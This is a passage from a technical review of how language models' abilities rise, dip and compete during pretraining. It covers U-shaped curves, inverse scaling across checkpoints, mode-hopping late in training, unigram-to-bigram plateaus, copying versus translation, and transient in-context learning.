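taken over *x* from 0.58 to 0.67 to avoid the edges of the stretch. An offset of 0 means that the network treats the exceptions as regular, and 0.8 is the correct value. The depth of the dip is

*D* = offset at the first peak − offset at the following low point.

Averaged over 20 runs, the offset fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then recovered towards 0.8, so *D* was about 0.22. The error on regular points kept falling during the dip. *D* was about 0.5 when 2.5% of the training points were exceptions, and almost zero when 40% were. Sabatelli also tried three other curves with the same raised stretch. One had a deeper dip than the sine (*D* = 0.356), and another had almost no dip (*D* = 0.005).

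Sabatelli interprets the first peak as early learning of the exceptions and leaves open why one curve lacks the dip. There may be a simpler explanation for both. The sine averages about −0.70 over the measured stretch, so a network that output zero everywhere would have an offset of +0.70 without learning anything about the exceptions. As the network learned the sine, its output there would drop, then rise again once it learned the exceptions.

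The curve without a dip fits this explanation, because it averages about +0.48 over the same stretch. A network that output zero would start with an offset of −0.48 there and could rise to 0.8 without dipping. The early model that always favours "is" does well on singular subjects for a similar reason.

This calculation does not settle whether the network learned anything about the exceptions. The error on them fell at first, which suggests some learning, but a rough first fit to the whole curve could have the same effect. A good test would be to move the exceptions to a part of the sine above zero. If the error still fell and then rose there, the network would have learned something about the exceptions and then partly lost it.

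### Dips in Chinese grammar

In *ZhoBLiMP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for U-shaped learning curves in Chinese grammar. Their test contains about 35,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, covering 15 grammatical phenomena. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher average log-probability per token. They trained models of five sizes on Chinese books, three times each, and tested 47 checkpoints from every run, 705 in all.

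Accuracy on most phenomena barely rose over the first 100 million tokens. On at least four of them, it then dipped slightly, climbed, and levelled off at around 1 billion tokens.

Small dips in grammar scores may be noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that differences of a few points on the English counterpart of this test were smaller than the variation between checkpoints of a single run. Each point on the Chinese curves averages 15 models, which reduces this problem. But Liu and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that includes a term for a dip, so the fitted curves are weaker evidence of a dip than the points themselves.

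To find a cause, they examined one type of sentence in detail. "That man will do what?" is an acceptable question in Chinese, but "Any man will do what?" is not. They compared the model's preferences in the first half of the sentence, "that man" or "any man", with its preferences in the rest.

Within the first million tokens, a model with 410 million parameters began to favour "any" in the first half and had no preference in the second, so its accuracy fell. Between 10 and 100 million tokens, its preference in the first half reversed. Around 100 million, it also began to favour the acceptable sentence in the second half, and its accuracy rose.

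Liu and colleagues conjecture that models first learn local features, such as which words make a likely phrase, and only later learn dependencies that span the sentence. This fits the order found in English agreement, where the nearest noun influences the model's choice of verb earlier in training than the subject does. But the drop in their example comes long before the general dip at about 100 million tokens, so it cannot directly explain the dip. The example shows what misled the model on one of the test's 118 sentence types, while for the others the curves show only that accuracy fell.

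Not every aspect of grammar has such a dip. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly Pythia and OLMo 3 models preferred correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the preference stayed flat at first, began to grow before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, when the correct form was 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The paper reports no general relapse, but its curve averages nouns, verbs and pronouns, so a dip in one of them might not show.

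### When a memorised phrase gets in the way

Errors that grow late often involve a habit that helps with ordinary text but produces wrong answers on the test. In Memo Trap, for example, a model is instructed to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but having memorised the saying makes it more likely to write "fonder".

As with "dance" and "tanzen", the answer can change because one word's logit rises while the other's stays the same, but here the new answer is wrong. The instruction may influence the model as much as before, but the model now follows the saying because it has memorized it more strongly.

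A good early score might not reflect an ability to follow instructions. "Heavy" appears in the prompt, so a model that just copies words from the prompt would favour it. *Resisting Correction*, a related test, has the same weakness. The model must repeat a sentence that contains a typing error, such as "prios" for "priors", without correcting it. A model can succeed by copying, and knowing English spelling makes it more likely to fail.

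Memorisation alone may not explain the habit. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, much word-for-word memorisation happens early in training. If famous sayings are learned early, a decline that continues for hundreds of billions of tokens must have a further cause, such as a growing tendency to rely on memorised text over the prompt.

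### Scores that fall during training

Michaelov and Bergen measured the effect of training separately from that of model size. They tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens, and for each task fitted

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b*₁ × log(parameters) + *b*₂ × log(tokens) + *b*₃ × log(parameters) × log(tokens).

A negative *b*₂ means accuracy falls as training continues, and a negative *b*₃ means it falls faster in larger models. Both were clearly negative on five tasks: Memo Trap, two versions of a test of common misconceptions, a test of judging bets, and Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model must break an alternating pattern such as "A, B, A, B". On three more tasks, including Resisting Correction, only the largest model or models got worse. These three are the rest of the eight declines in the 12-billion-parameter model, and they are less certain.

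*Inverse Scaling* tracked Anthropic's models for up to 400 billion training tokens, and the shape of the performance curve depended heavily on the task. Performance on Pattern Match Suppression fell sharply at around 1 billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it fell later. On Memo Trap, smaller models tended to improve throughout training, while larger ones improved and then got worse. The Pythia analysis started with a checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, so it would have missed any earlier rise or fall.

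Some reversals in accuracy during training probably mean little. In one test of logical deduction, accuracy flipped several times. The answer to every question in that test is "yes", so the score measures only how often the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". A small change in those probabilities can move the score from near 0% to near 100%.

Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and Resisting Correction each offer one right answer and one wrong answer. A fall in accuracy therefore shows which error became more common, but it can't show that this error replaced another, because each question allows only one. The misconception tests offer several wrong answers, so a fall in overall accuracy doesn't show which error became more common.

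### Training time and model size

Researchers use the term inverse scaling when larger models do worse than smaller ones, which is the more common use, and also when a single model gets worse during training. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example of the first. On 115 problems that showed this reversal, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. No model lost an ability in that comparison, because it was between separate, finished models.

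A decline over training and a decline with model size can occur together, as they did on Memo Trap, but neither implies the other. Michaelov and Bergen used only tasks already known for declines with size, so we can't tell from their study how often performance declines over training but not with size.

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, complicates even comparisons within a single run. Most training runs lower it gradually, and a model benefits from completing that schedule. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse than models given a complete run of the same length.

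This makes a late recovery harder to interpret, since part of it may come from the end of the schedule. It does not explain a late decline. Only the final model has completed its schedule, so the effect should favour it over the earlier checkpoint.

### Falls that may not be new errors

Sometimes the training procedure causes the decline. In one run described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense, began to fall about halfway through, even though the loss on held-out text stayed level or kept falling. The developers traced the run's problems to its unusual set-up, including an overly aggressive schedule for masking parts of the model's input or internal signals. They report lower accuracy but do not say which wrong answers became more common.

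Another measure that rises and then falls does not count errors at all. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well a model's surprisal predicts the time people take to read each word. They fitted reading times with and without surprisal and took the difference in fit:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

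In Pythia models, this measure peaks at about 2 billion tokens and then declines, although the models keep getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the peak comes from the rapid formation of specialised attention heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence. They trained small GPT-2 models in which these heads formed at different times, and the timing of the peak shifted accordingly for three of the four sets of reading data.

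Their evidence for a causal link is mixed. Switching off individual heads produced no clear pattern after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between related words.

The penalty improved the final fit to reading times and weakened the decline, but usually did not remove it. Penalising copying heads gave less consistent results. The peak comes at about the time Pythia's predictions most resemble the frequencies of word pairs and triples, which is another possible explanation.

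A model can get worse at predicting reading times without making more mistakes. For example, it may easily predict a rare name that slows a person down. These results therefore show that the models became less like human readers, not that they lost an ability or acquired a new type of error.

### Sudden relapses late in training

Recent evidence comes from models that had already processed trillions of tokens. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model family, with prompts in which an easy pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to the example questions are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern prefers 4, while one that subtracts prefers 8.

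The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this test at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such switches mode-hopping. Accuracy on the two-name test is below chance during only one period, early in training, but these drops recur throughout the later part of the run.

They found similar swings in tests with other tempting answers. In one, the examples label positive reviews "negative" and the model has to adopt the reversed labels. Another uses trick questions, such as the one about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The 7-billion-parameter model was often stuck with the tempting answer throughout training, so it had no good performance to lose.

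Several checks suggest that the swings are not a measurement error. Scores on ten ordinary tests stayed stable over the same checkpoints. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so they do not come only from scoring each item as right or wrong. One further training step hardly changed the results, even at a high learning rate, so a checkpoint's behaviour is not highly sensitive to small changes in its weights. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

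The training text was randomly shuffled, so a planned change in the data cannot explain the swings either. Wen and colleagues suggest that different computations compete for limited capacity and that the text in each stretch of training affects which one dominates.

A model can relapse on one test without a general loss of ability. Checkpoints that followed the misleading pattern on one dataset often did not follow it on another, even within the same kind of test. All the questions in a dataset share the same kind of misleading examples, so a change in how the model responds to those examples can affect most of its answers at once. A fall from 81% to 0% may reflect one such change rather than hundreds of separate failures at subtraction.

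As in Memo Trap, the tests with a fixed wrong answer show which error returns. At 2.19 trillion tokens, the model preferred the next number in the sequence on every question. It switched between the correct answer and one known error, not between types of error. Another test required the model to infer a historical figure's identity from biographical facts and then answer questions about that person. Accuracy on the harder questions swung between 20% and 95%, but this test had no fixed wrong answer, so it shows only that accuracy fell and recovered.

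The differences can persist after pretraining. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint also resisted 53% of attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one.

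## Why does the simpler strategy come first, and does it delay the better one?

In most of the cases described so far, models used a crude strategy before a better one. They predicted from word frequencies before word pairs, copied words before translating them, and matched verbs to the nearest noun before matching them to the subject. The usual explanation is that the crude strategy needs fewer parts of the network to work together. It is less certain whether the crude strategy delays the better one. Experiments with very small transformers suggest that it can, but in the closest test on a larger language model, discouraging copying did not make translation and similar abilities appear noticeably earlier.

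### Why more parts take longer to learn

A simple strategy can lower the loss as soon as one part of the network starts to work. A strategy with several parts may lower it only once all of them work, so training hardly strengthens any of them at first.

An invented calculation, much simpler than real training, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a strategy works as well as the product of the strengths of its parts, where 1 is full strength, and training strengthens each part at a rate equal to the product of the others. A part that works alone then grows at a constant rate of 1. With two parts of strengths *a* and *b*,

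rate of change of *a* = *b*, and rate of change of *b* = *a*.

If both start at 0.01, each grows at first a hundred times more slowly than a part that works alone.

| Parts needed | Time to full strength from 0.01 | Time to full strength from 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 49 |

At time 2.3, halfway through the time it takes to reach full strength, the two-part strategy has only 1% of its final effect, so most of its rise comes in a short burst at the end. How long the three-part strategy takes also depends heavily on its starting strength. This arithmetic suggests why simple strategies come first, why better ones can seem to appear suddenly, and why runs with different random starting weights might acquire them at very different times. Real networks differ from this simplified case because the push on each part weakens as the loss falls, and a part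 may be useful by itself.

Simple strategies may also come first because they help more often. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in its training text by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came after it. Translation helps far less often, because few sentences in ordinary training text, such as the nine-language model's, come with a translation. "Simple" is also hard to define without looking at what models learn first, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that researchers often leave the term vague. A fair test of whether simplicity explains the order needs a task in which the better strategy would help on nearly every token from the start.

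### Predicting sequences from random Markov chains

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed such a task using Markov chains, which produce a sequence of states by choosing each one at random with probabilities that depend only on the state before it. Every training sequence came from a different chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself and could not memorise them. Most chains had two or three states. The model was a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward blocks.

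Suppose there are two states and the sequence so far is 1 2 1 2 1 2 1. The unigram rule uses only how often each state has occurred. State 1 makes up four of the seven, so its estimated probability is 4/7, or about 57%.

The bigram rule looks at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Its estimate for a candidate next state is

(*c* + 1) / (*N* + *k*),

where *c* is how often the candidate has followed the current state, *N* is how often any state has followed it, and *k* is the number of states. The current state is 1, and state 2 followed it all three times, so state 2 gets (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 4/5 and state 1 gets 1/5. The added 1 and *k* keep the estimate from reaching certainty after only a few observations. Both rules use frequencies within the current sequence, unlike the *n*-gram phases of ordinary language models, which reflect frequencies in the training text.

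The transformer first gave all states about the same probability. Its loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram rule, stayed nearly flat for a long time, and dropped again almost to the lowest possible level. Edelman and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions were from those of each rule. The predictions were closer to the unigram rule's during the plateau and moved to the bigram rule's at the second drop. Ten runs with different random seeds all followed this course, but the drops came at different times.

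The bigram rule would have been useful throughout, so it can't have come second because it was rarely useful. The number of parts it requires is a better explanation. A transformer with only one layer never made the second drop. In a harder version, where the next state depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Models with one head per layer never did better than the bigram rule.

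### How one layer's learning depends on the other

The bigram rule depends on both layers working together. In the first layer, each position receives the state just before it. In the second, the last position attends to every position that received the current state. After 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, the current state is 1, so the last position attends to the three positions that hold a 2.

To analyse how this develops, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model with two sets of weights. It can be written as

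score of state *i* = sum over positions *t* that hold *i*, and over distances *d*, of *v*(*d*) × *W*(current state, state *d* places before *t*).

The first layer's weights, *v*, determine how far back each position attends. The second layer's weights, *W*, determine how strongly two states match. The model follows the bigram rule if *v* is 1 for one place back and 0 for every other distance, and *W* is 1 for identical states and 0 for different ones. It follows the unigram rule if *v* is 1 for the current position and *W* is the same for every pair of states.

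Training starts with all the *W* values equal. The score then adds up occurrences of *i* whatever states came before them, which is already close to the unigram rule. It also means that the first layer gets no useful signal. The effect of *v*(*d*) on the score is

sum over positions *t* that hold *i* of *W*(current state, state *d* places before *t*).

If all the *W* values are equal, this only counts how often *i* occurs and doesn't favour looking one place back. The second layer, however, gets a useful signal at the start. Edelman and colleagues calculated that, with two states, the first training step raises *W* about four times as much for identical states as for different ones. After that, the effect of *v*(1) depends on how often *i* has followed the current state, and the second training step makes *v*(1) the largest of the *v* values.

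The calculation explains the order of events in the reduced model but only partly explains the plateau. The reduced model spent little or no time at the unigram rule, and in the full transformer it was less clear that the second layer learned first. One detail does suggest that the two models learn in similar ways. The calculation predicts that training will also raise *v* for looking back three places, five places and so on, although only looking back one place is useful. The transformer's first layer developed the same odd-numbered pattern shortly before the second drop in the loss.

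### Does the unigram rule delay the bigram rule?

To test whether the unigram rule delays learning of the bigram rule, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains where the unigram rule is no better than guessing. For example, if a two-state chain always has a 90% chance of staying in its current state, both states are equally common in the long run. The unigram rule then gives each state a 50% probability, while the bigram rule can predict the next state with 90% confidence. Transformers trained on chains like this learned the bigram rule much faster and without a long plateau, even when they were tested on the original chains.

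The paper is right to conclude only that the unigram rule "may delay" the bigram rule. Training on chains where frequencies are useless also makes the bigram rule more valuable, because all of the possible improvement now depends on it. It also makes the signal for the bigram rule clearer, since by the paper's calculation the first training step on such chains raises *W* only for identical states. Either change could speed up learning even if the unigram rule had caused no delay. Keeping the original chains and blocking the unigram rule in some other way would help show whether it does.

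Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, offer a reason why a network that has reached a simple rule might stay there. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is an average over many predictions of

error in the prediction × sensitivity of the prediction to that weight.

On the chain with a 90% chance of staying in the same state, a network that follows the unigram rule gives state 1 a probability that is 0.4 too low after state 1 and 0.4 too high after state 2. If the sensitivity does not depend on which state came last, these errors average to zero. Training then has no direction in which to move the weights, even though every prediction is wrong.

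Varre and colleagues proved that the slope vanishes in this way for all the shorter rules, such as unigrams, bigrams and trigrams in a task that requires 4-grams. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer and is exact only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. In their 4-gram experiment, the loss levelled off at almost exactly the values for the unigram, bigram and trigram rules. This makes the delay more plausible, because reaching a simple rule can nearly halt training. But the proof does not show that a network that avoided the simple rule would reach the better one sooner.

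How long a simple phase lasts also depends on the data. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) used a fixed set of chains instead of new ones for each sequence. The number of chains, the length of the sequences, and the amount of training all affected whether the model relied on unigram or bigram statistics.

### The same ability at different times

In language models, too, the timing varies from run to run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. They counted the ability to complete the repetition as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model gave the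 missing token the highest probability.

Runs of the same size acquired the ability at widely different steps, and some of the smaller models never did. All ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters acquired it, and larger models did so earlier on average. In the runs shown in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because of the gaps between Pythia's checkpoints, the jump could have taken up to about 2 billion tokens.

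To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns of individual heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, leaving all the weights unchanged. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. Two of these heads had attended almost evenly to every token before the change. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. Both heads were necessary, much as both layers were in the Markov chain task.

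So the rest of the earlier network could already use the right attention patterns. But the experiment brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint and does not show how early in training the rest of the network was ready. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. When they repeated the search with other strings in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, so some heads are shared between prompts but many are not. The ability also appeared at different times for different strings.

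The same method worked for the sentence about Mary and John. Before the change, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to "John". Afterwards, it attended mostly to "Mary". This fits the idea that a model copies the right name only once something steers its attention away from the repeated one. Baherwani and colleagues note that most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small lack this ability. However, their test was harder than a forced choice, because "Mary" had to be more probable than every other token.

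A strategy with few parts can still take long to learn if those parts are hard to find. In one artificial task, a transformer had to compute each new cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule was equally simple for every row length, but in longer rows there were more wrong cells to attend to. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With an added bias that directed attention to the right cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps.

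Chance can also affect how well a model performs at the end of training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 addition models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. The share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have reported a sudden new ability.

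The training data changed the odds in a similar way. The same researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and the output weights of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model 80 times, and each time trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

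Random timing can produce such a split, because a run that needs more training than it gets ends as a failure. That may be why some small Pythia models never learned to repeat a string. Random timing is a less likely explanation for the addition models, which trained until they stopped improving on numbers of familiar length. Some of them probably settled on a method that does not work on longer numbers.

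### A similar order in different models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that models acquire abilities in a stable order, even if the timing is partly random. It proposes the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which says that this order holds across models that differ in size and training data, and that models learn simple skills before the more complex ones built from them.

The researchers tested this with 91 tasks. They treated 53 as simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a capital or translating a word. The other 38 combined several steps, such as translating "hello" into Spanish and writing the result backwards. The models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360 families. The researchers report nine models in the text, but their main comparison includes ten. They counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model reached at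 least 80% accuracy.

For each pair of models, the researchers ranked the tasks by when each model acquired them and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For *n* tasks without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

A ρ of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relationship. If two models acquire five skills in the same order except for two swapped neighbours, ρ is 0.9. Over the 45 pairs of models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came first. Changing the case of letters came next, then word forms such as plurals, and then tasks that require knowledge, including translation.

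This is good evidence for a broad order, although the agreement depends on the criterion. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when a skill counted as acquired once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. The researchers argue that this criterion is misleading, because a model that is always bad at a task can reach half of its best score early. They also placed every skill a model never acquired at the end of its ranking. If two models fail at the same difficult tasks, this raises their correlation without showing that they learned anything in the same order.

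The evidence that complex skills follow their components is weaker. The expected order held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, the model acquired the combined skill before one of its components, and in 3, before both. The scoring alone should also produce some of the agreement. If a model is 85% accurate at translating and 85% accurate at reversing words, and the errors are independent, it does both correctly only 72% of the time. The model would then reach the 80% threshold later on the combined task than on either component, even if combining them required no further learning.

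The study used about 20 checkpoints per model, tens of billions of tokens apart. The nine-language model's entire training run would span only about two such intervals, so the checkpoints are too far apart to show how long copying lasts before translation begins.

### How the order can be stable when the timing is random

A stable order and random timing are compatible if the typical times of two abilities are far enough apart. Suppose the time at which a run acquires each ability varies independently and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that differences are measured in doublings of training time. The probability that the first ability comes before the second is then

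Φ(gap / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)),

where the gap is the difference between the typical times, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let both standard deviations be one doubling, which means that one run can easily take twice as long as another. If the second ability typically takes eight times as much training as the first, the gap is three doublings and the order holds in 98% of runs. If it takes only about 1.4 times as much, the gap is half a doubling and the order holds in 64%.

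These numbers are invented, but an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues comes close to the case with no gap. Their transformers had to compute 16 output bits, each from a different set of three input bits. The outputs were all of the same kind and equally complex, and runs with different seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. But copying and translation differ greatly in how often they help, and probably in how many parts they need.

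The order can also hold for two other reasons. If a run learns everything slowly, it acquires every ability late, but in the same order. And an ability that depends on another cannot come before it, however much the timing varies.

Nobody has measured both properties together on a large scale. The study of 91 tasks compared different models but did not repeat any model's training. Baherwani and colleagues had ten runs per model size but only four tasks. With many tasks and many runs, researchers could check whether the order varies mainly among abilities that appear at similar times, as this explanation predicts.

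### Does copying delay translation?

Şahin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained normally, and for the other, the loss excluded the 31.7% of tokens that can be predicted by copying. They call this method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The method sharply reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the normal model correctly continued a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time, while the HAPAX model did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference did not come from training on fewer tokens.

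They then tested 34 tasks that require an answer not given in the prompt, including word translation from eight languages into English. When they made sure that none of the examples contained the right answer, both models began to improve on these tasks as a group at about the same time. So copying of this kind does not seem to be a necessary step towards such abilities, or to delay them much.

At the end of training, the HAPAX model translated slightly better, with an average accuracy of 6.1% compared with 4.3%. The largest gain was in translating from Spanish, with 11.7% compared with 7.0%. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also left out tokens predictable from closely related ones, reached 7.9%, but it was worse at other tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, so its better translations were not part of a general improvement. The accuracies do not show whether the HAPAX models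 had learned more translations or only copied less often when they should have translated. The low scores also make it hard to tell when translation began.

HAPAX excludes exactly the cases where copying the earlier continuation gives the right answer. Copying it is wrong in all the cases that still count, so training penalises this copying instead of just not rewarding it. The effect is visible in the attention heads. Among the ten heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token to be copied, Şahin and colleagues found that six lowered that token's probability in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the normal model. Training still rewarded some other copying, because a repeated word counted if the word before it was different this time.

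A more neutral experiment would change the text to make copying more or less useful. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two quantities that researchers could vary. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. If a ten-token sequence has four repeats, and two of them are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5.

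*Patterning* (2026) shows that reweighting the training text can control how copying heads develop, at least in a small language model. Giving more weight to text with repeated patterns made the heads form earlier and become stronger, while giving it less weight delayed them or, in the extreme case, prevented them from forming. The experiment did not measure what the model learned to do instead of copying.

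Training on artificial data before ordinary text can also change when a model learns a skill. Baherwani and colleagues first trained 160-million-parameter models on nested brackets or on patterns generated by simple rules. These models learned sooner how to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt, but they did not consistently learn sooner how to continue a numbered list. These results are preliminary because the study used only four seeds and the timing varies so much between runs.

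No published experiment appears to have varied how useful copying is in a language model's pretraining text and measured when translation or the suppression of repeated names begins. The experiments that mixed sentences from the name task into small models' Wikipedia training text instead varied how often the models had to suppress a repeated name. If copying delays translation, making repeated tokens a less reliable guide to what comes next should make translation begin earlier, even if the amount of translated text in the training data stays the same.

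## How can two strategies help each other and still compete?

Two strategies can help each other by sharing part of a network and still compete for another part that cannot serve both. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found this arrangement in a small transformer that first read its answers from the prompt and later recalled them from training, as described in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between competitors.

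### An ability that fades while the loss falls

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from the prompt without changing the weights. The nine-language model used it to infer from five word pairs that it should translate. Most researchers assumed that a model with this ability would keep it as long as the training loss kept falling.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn to use the examples in its prompt and later lose that ability. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Some of the same researchers had earlier stopped training on this task after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. In runs of up to 50 million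 steps, it peaked and then faded while the loss kept falling. Deeper models lost the ability too. It faded more slowly when the training data included more kinds of character, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

The model's ability to use the prompt can fade only if the model has something to replace that ability with. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of a different classification task, describes a training run where it has no replacement. The run has about 410 million different sets of classes, far too many to memorise, so the model has to keep using the prompt.

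### Two ways to find a label

To find out why the ability appears and then fades, Singh and colleagues reduced the task to two labelled images and a third to label. One of the labelled images always showed the same character as the third. The network had two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward blocks. The training data contained 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

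Suppose character X has the label 24 and character Y has the label 25. The prompt shows an X labelled 24, a Y labelled 25 and then another X. The network can arrive at 24 in two ways:

- *In-context strategy:* find the labelled image that resembles the new one and output the label beside it.
- *Recall strategy:* remember from training that X goes with 24, look for 24 among the labels in the prompt, and output it, whichever image it stands beside.

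The paper's name for the recall strategy is "context-constrained in-weights learning". The network has stored the pairing in its weights but can use it only if the right label appears in the prompt. When that label was missing, even a network trained 16 times as long as usual was right only 0.08% of the time. Guessing among all 12,800 labels would be right about 0.008% of the time.

Both strategies answer every training prompt correctly, so Singh and colleagues needed special prompts to tell them apart. The table shows how each strategy responds when the third image is an X.

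| Test | What the prompt contains | In-context strategy | Recall strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X and Y with the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random | Correct | Guesses |
| No matching image | No X, but the label 24 beside another character | Guesses | Correct |
| Swapped labels | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | Answers 25 | Answers 24 |

The test with swapped labels is the most informative because the two strategies give opposite answers on it. Its score is the share of prompts on which the network prefers the label beside the matching image. A score of 100% means the in-context strategy determines the answers, and 0% means the recall strategy does.

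The in-context strategy dominated first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies, and the balance shifted steadily towards recall. The score with swapped labels fell past 50% and ended at 0%, while accuracy without a matching image rose to 98.7%. Runs with other random seeds followed the same course with somewhat different timing.

### One layer stays the same and the other changes

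The in-context strategy works much like the bigram rule in a two-layer transformer. The first layer gives each label information about the image just before it. The second layer uses this information to match the new image to a label, and the network copies that label to the output.

The recall strategy uses the same second step, but in the first layer each label attends mainly to itself instead of to the image before it. Singh and colleagues believe that this layer learns to convert a label into something like a typical image of its character, though they could not verify this directly. In both strategies, the second layer would then compare the new image with whatever information the first layer has put at each label.

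To test this, they took the second layer from the end of a training run and put it into every earlier checkpoint of that run. In checkpoints whose own second layer had already formed, the swap made little difference. Checkpoints that had used the in-context strategy still used it, even though their new second layer came from a network that had abandoned it.

They then put the first layer from one checkpoint into all the later ones. This time the behaviour stayed as it had been at the checkpoint that supplied the layer, so the switch between strategies must happen mainly in the first layer. The layer swaps in the translation model followed the same logic but moved blocks of six to ten layers, so they could not locate a change this precisely.

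The sharing is surprising because a network with a single layer learned the recall strategy just as well. In the two-layer network, however, recall had come to depend on the first layer. When the researchers removed the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys, which help determine where its heads attend, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%. When they instead removed its influence on the values, the information those heads pick up, accuracy fell to 59.3%. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

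### Three conditions for a temporary strategy

Singh and colleagues conclude that a strategy can appear and then vanish if it is useful, lies on the way to the final strategy, and is faster to learn than that strategy.

A strategy is *useful* if it lowers the training loss. Here the strategy is guaranteed to be useful because the data is designed so that every training prompt contains an image that matches the new image.

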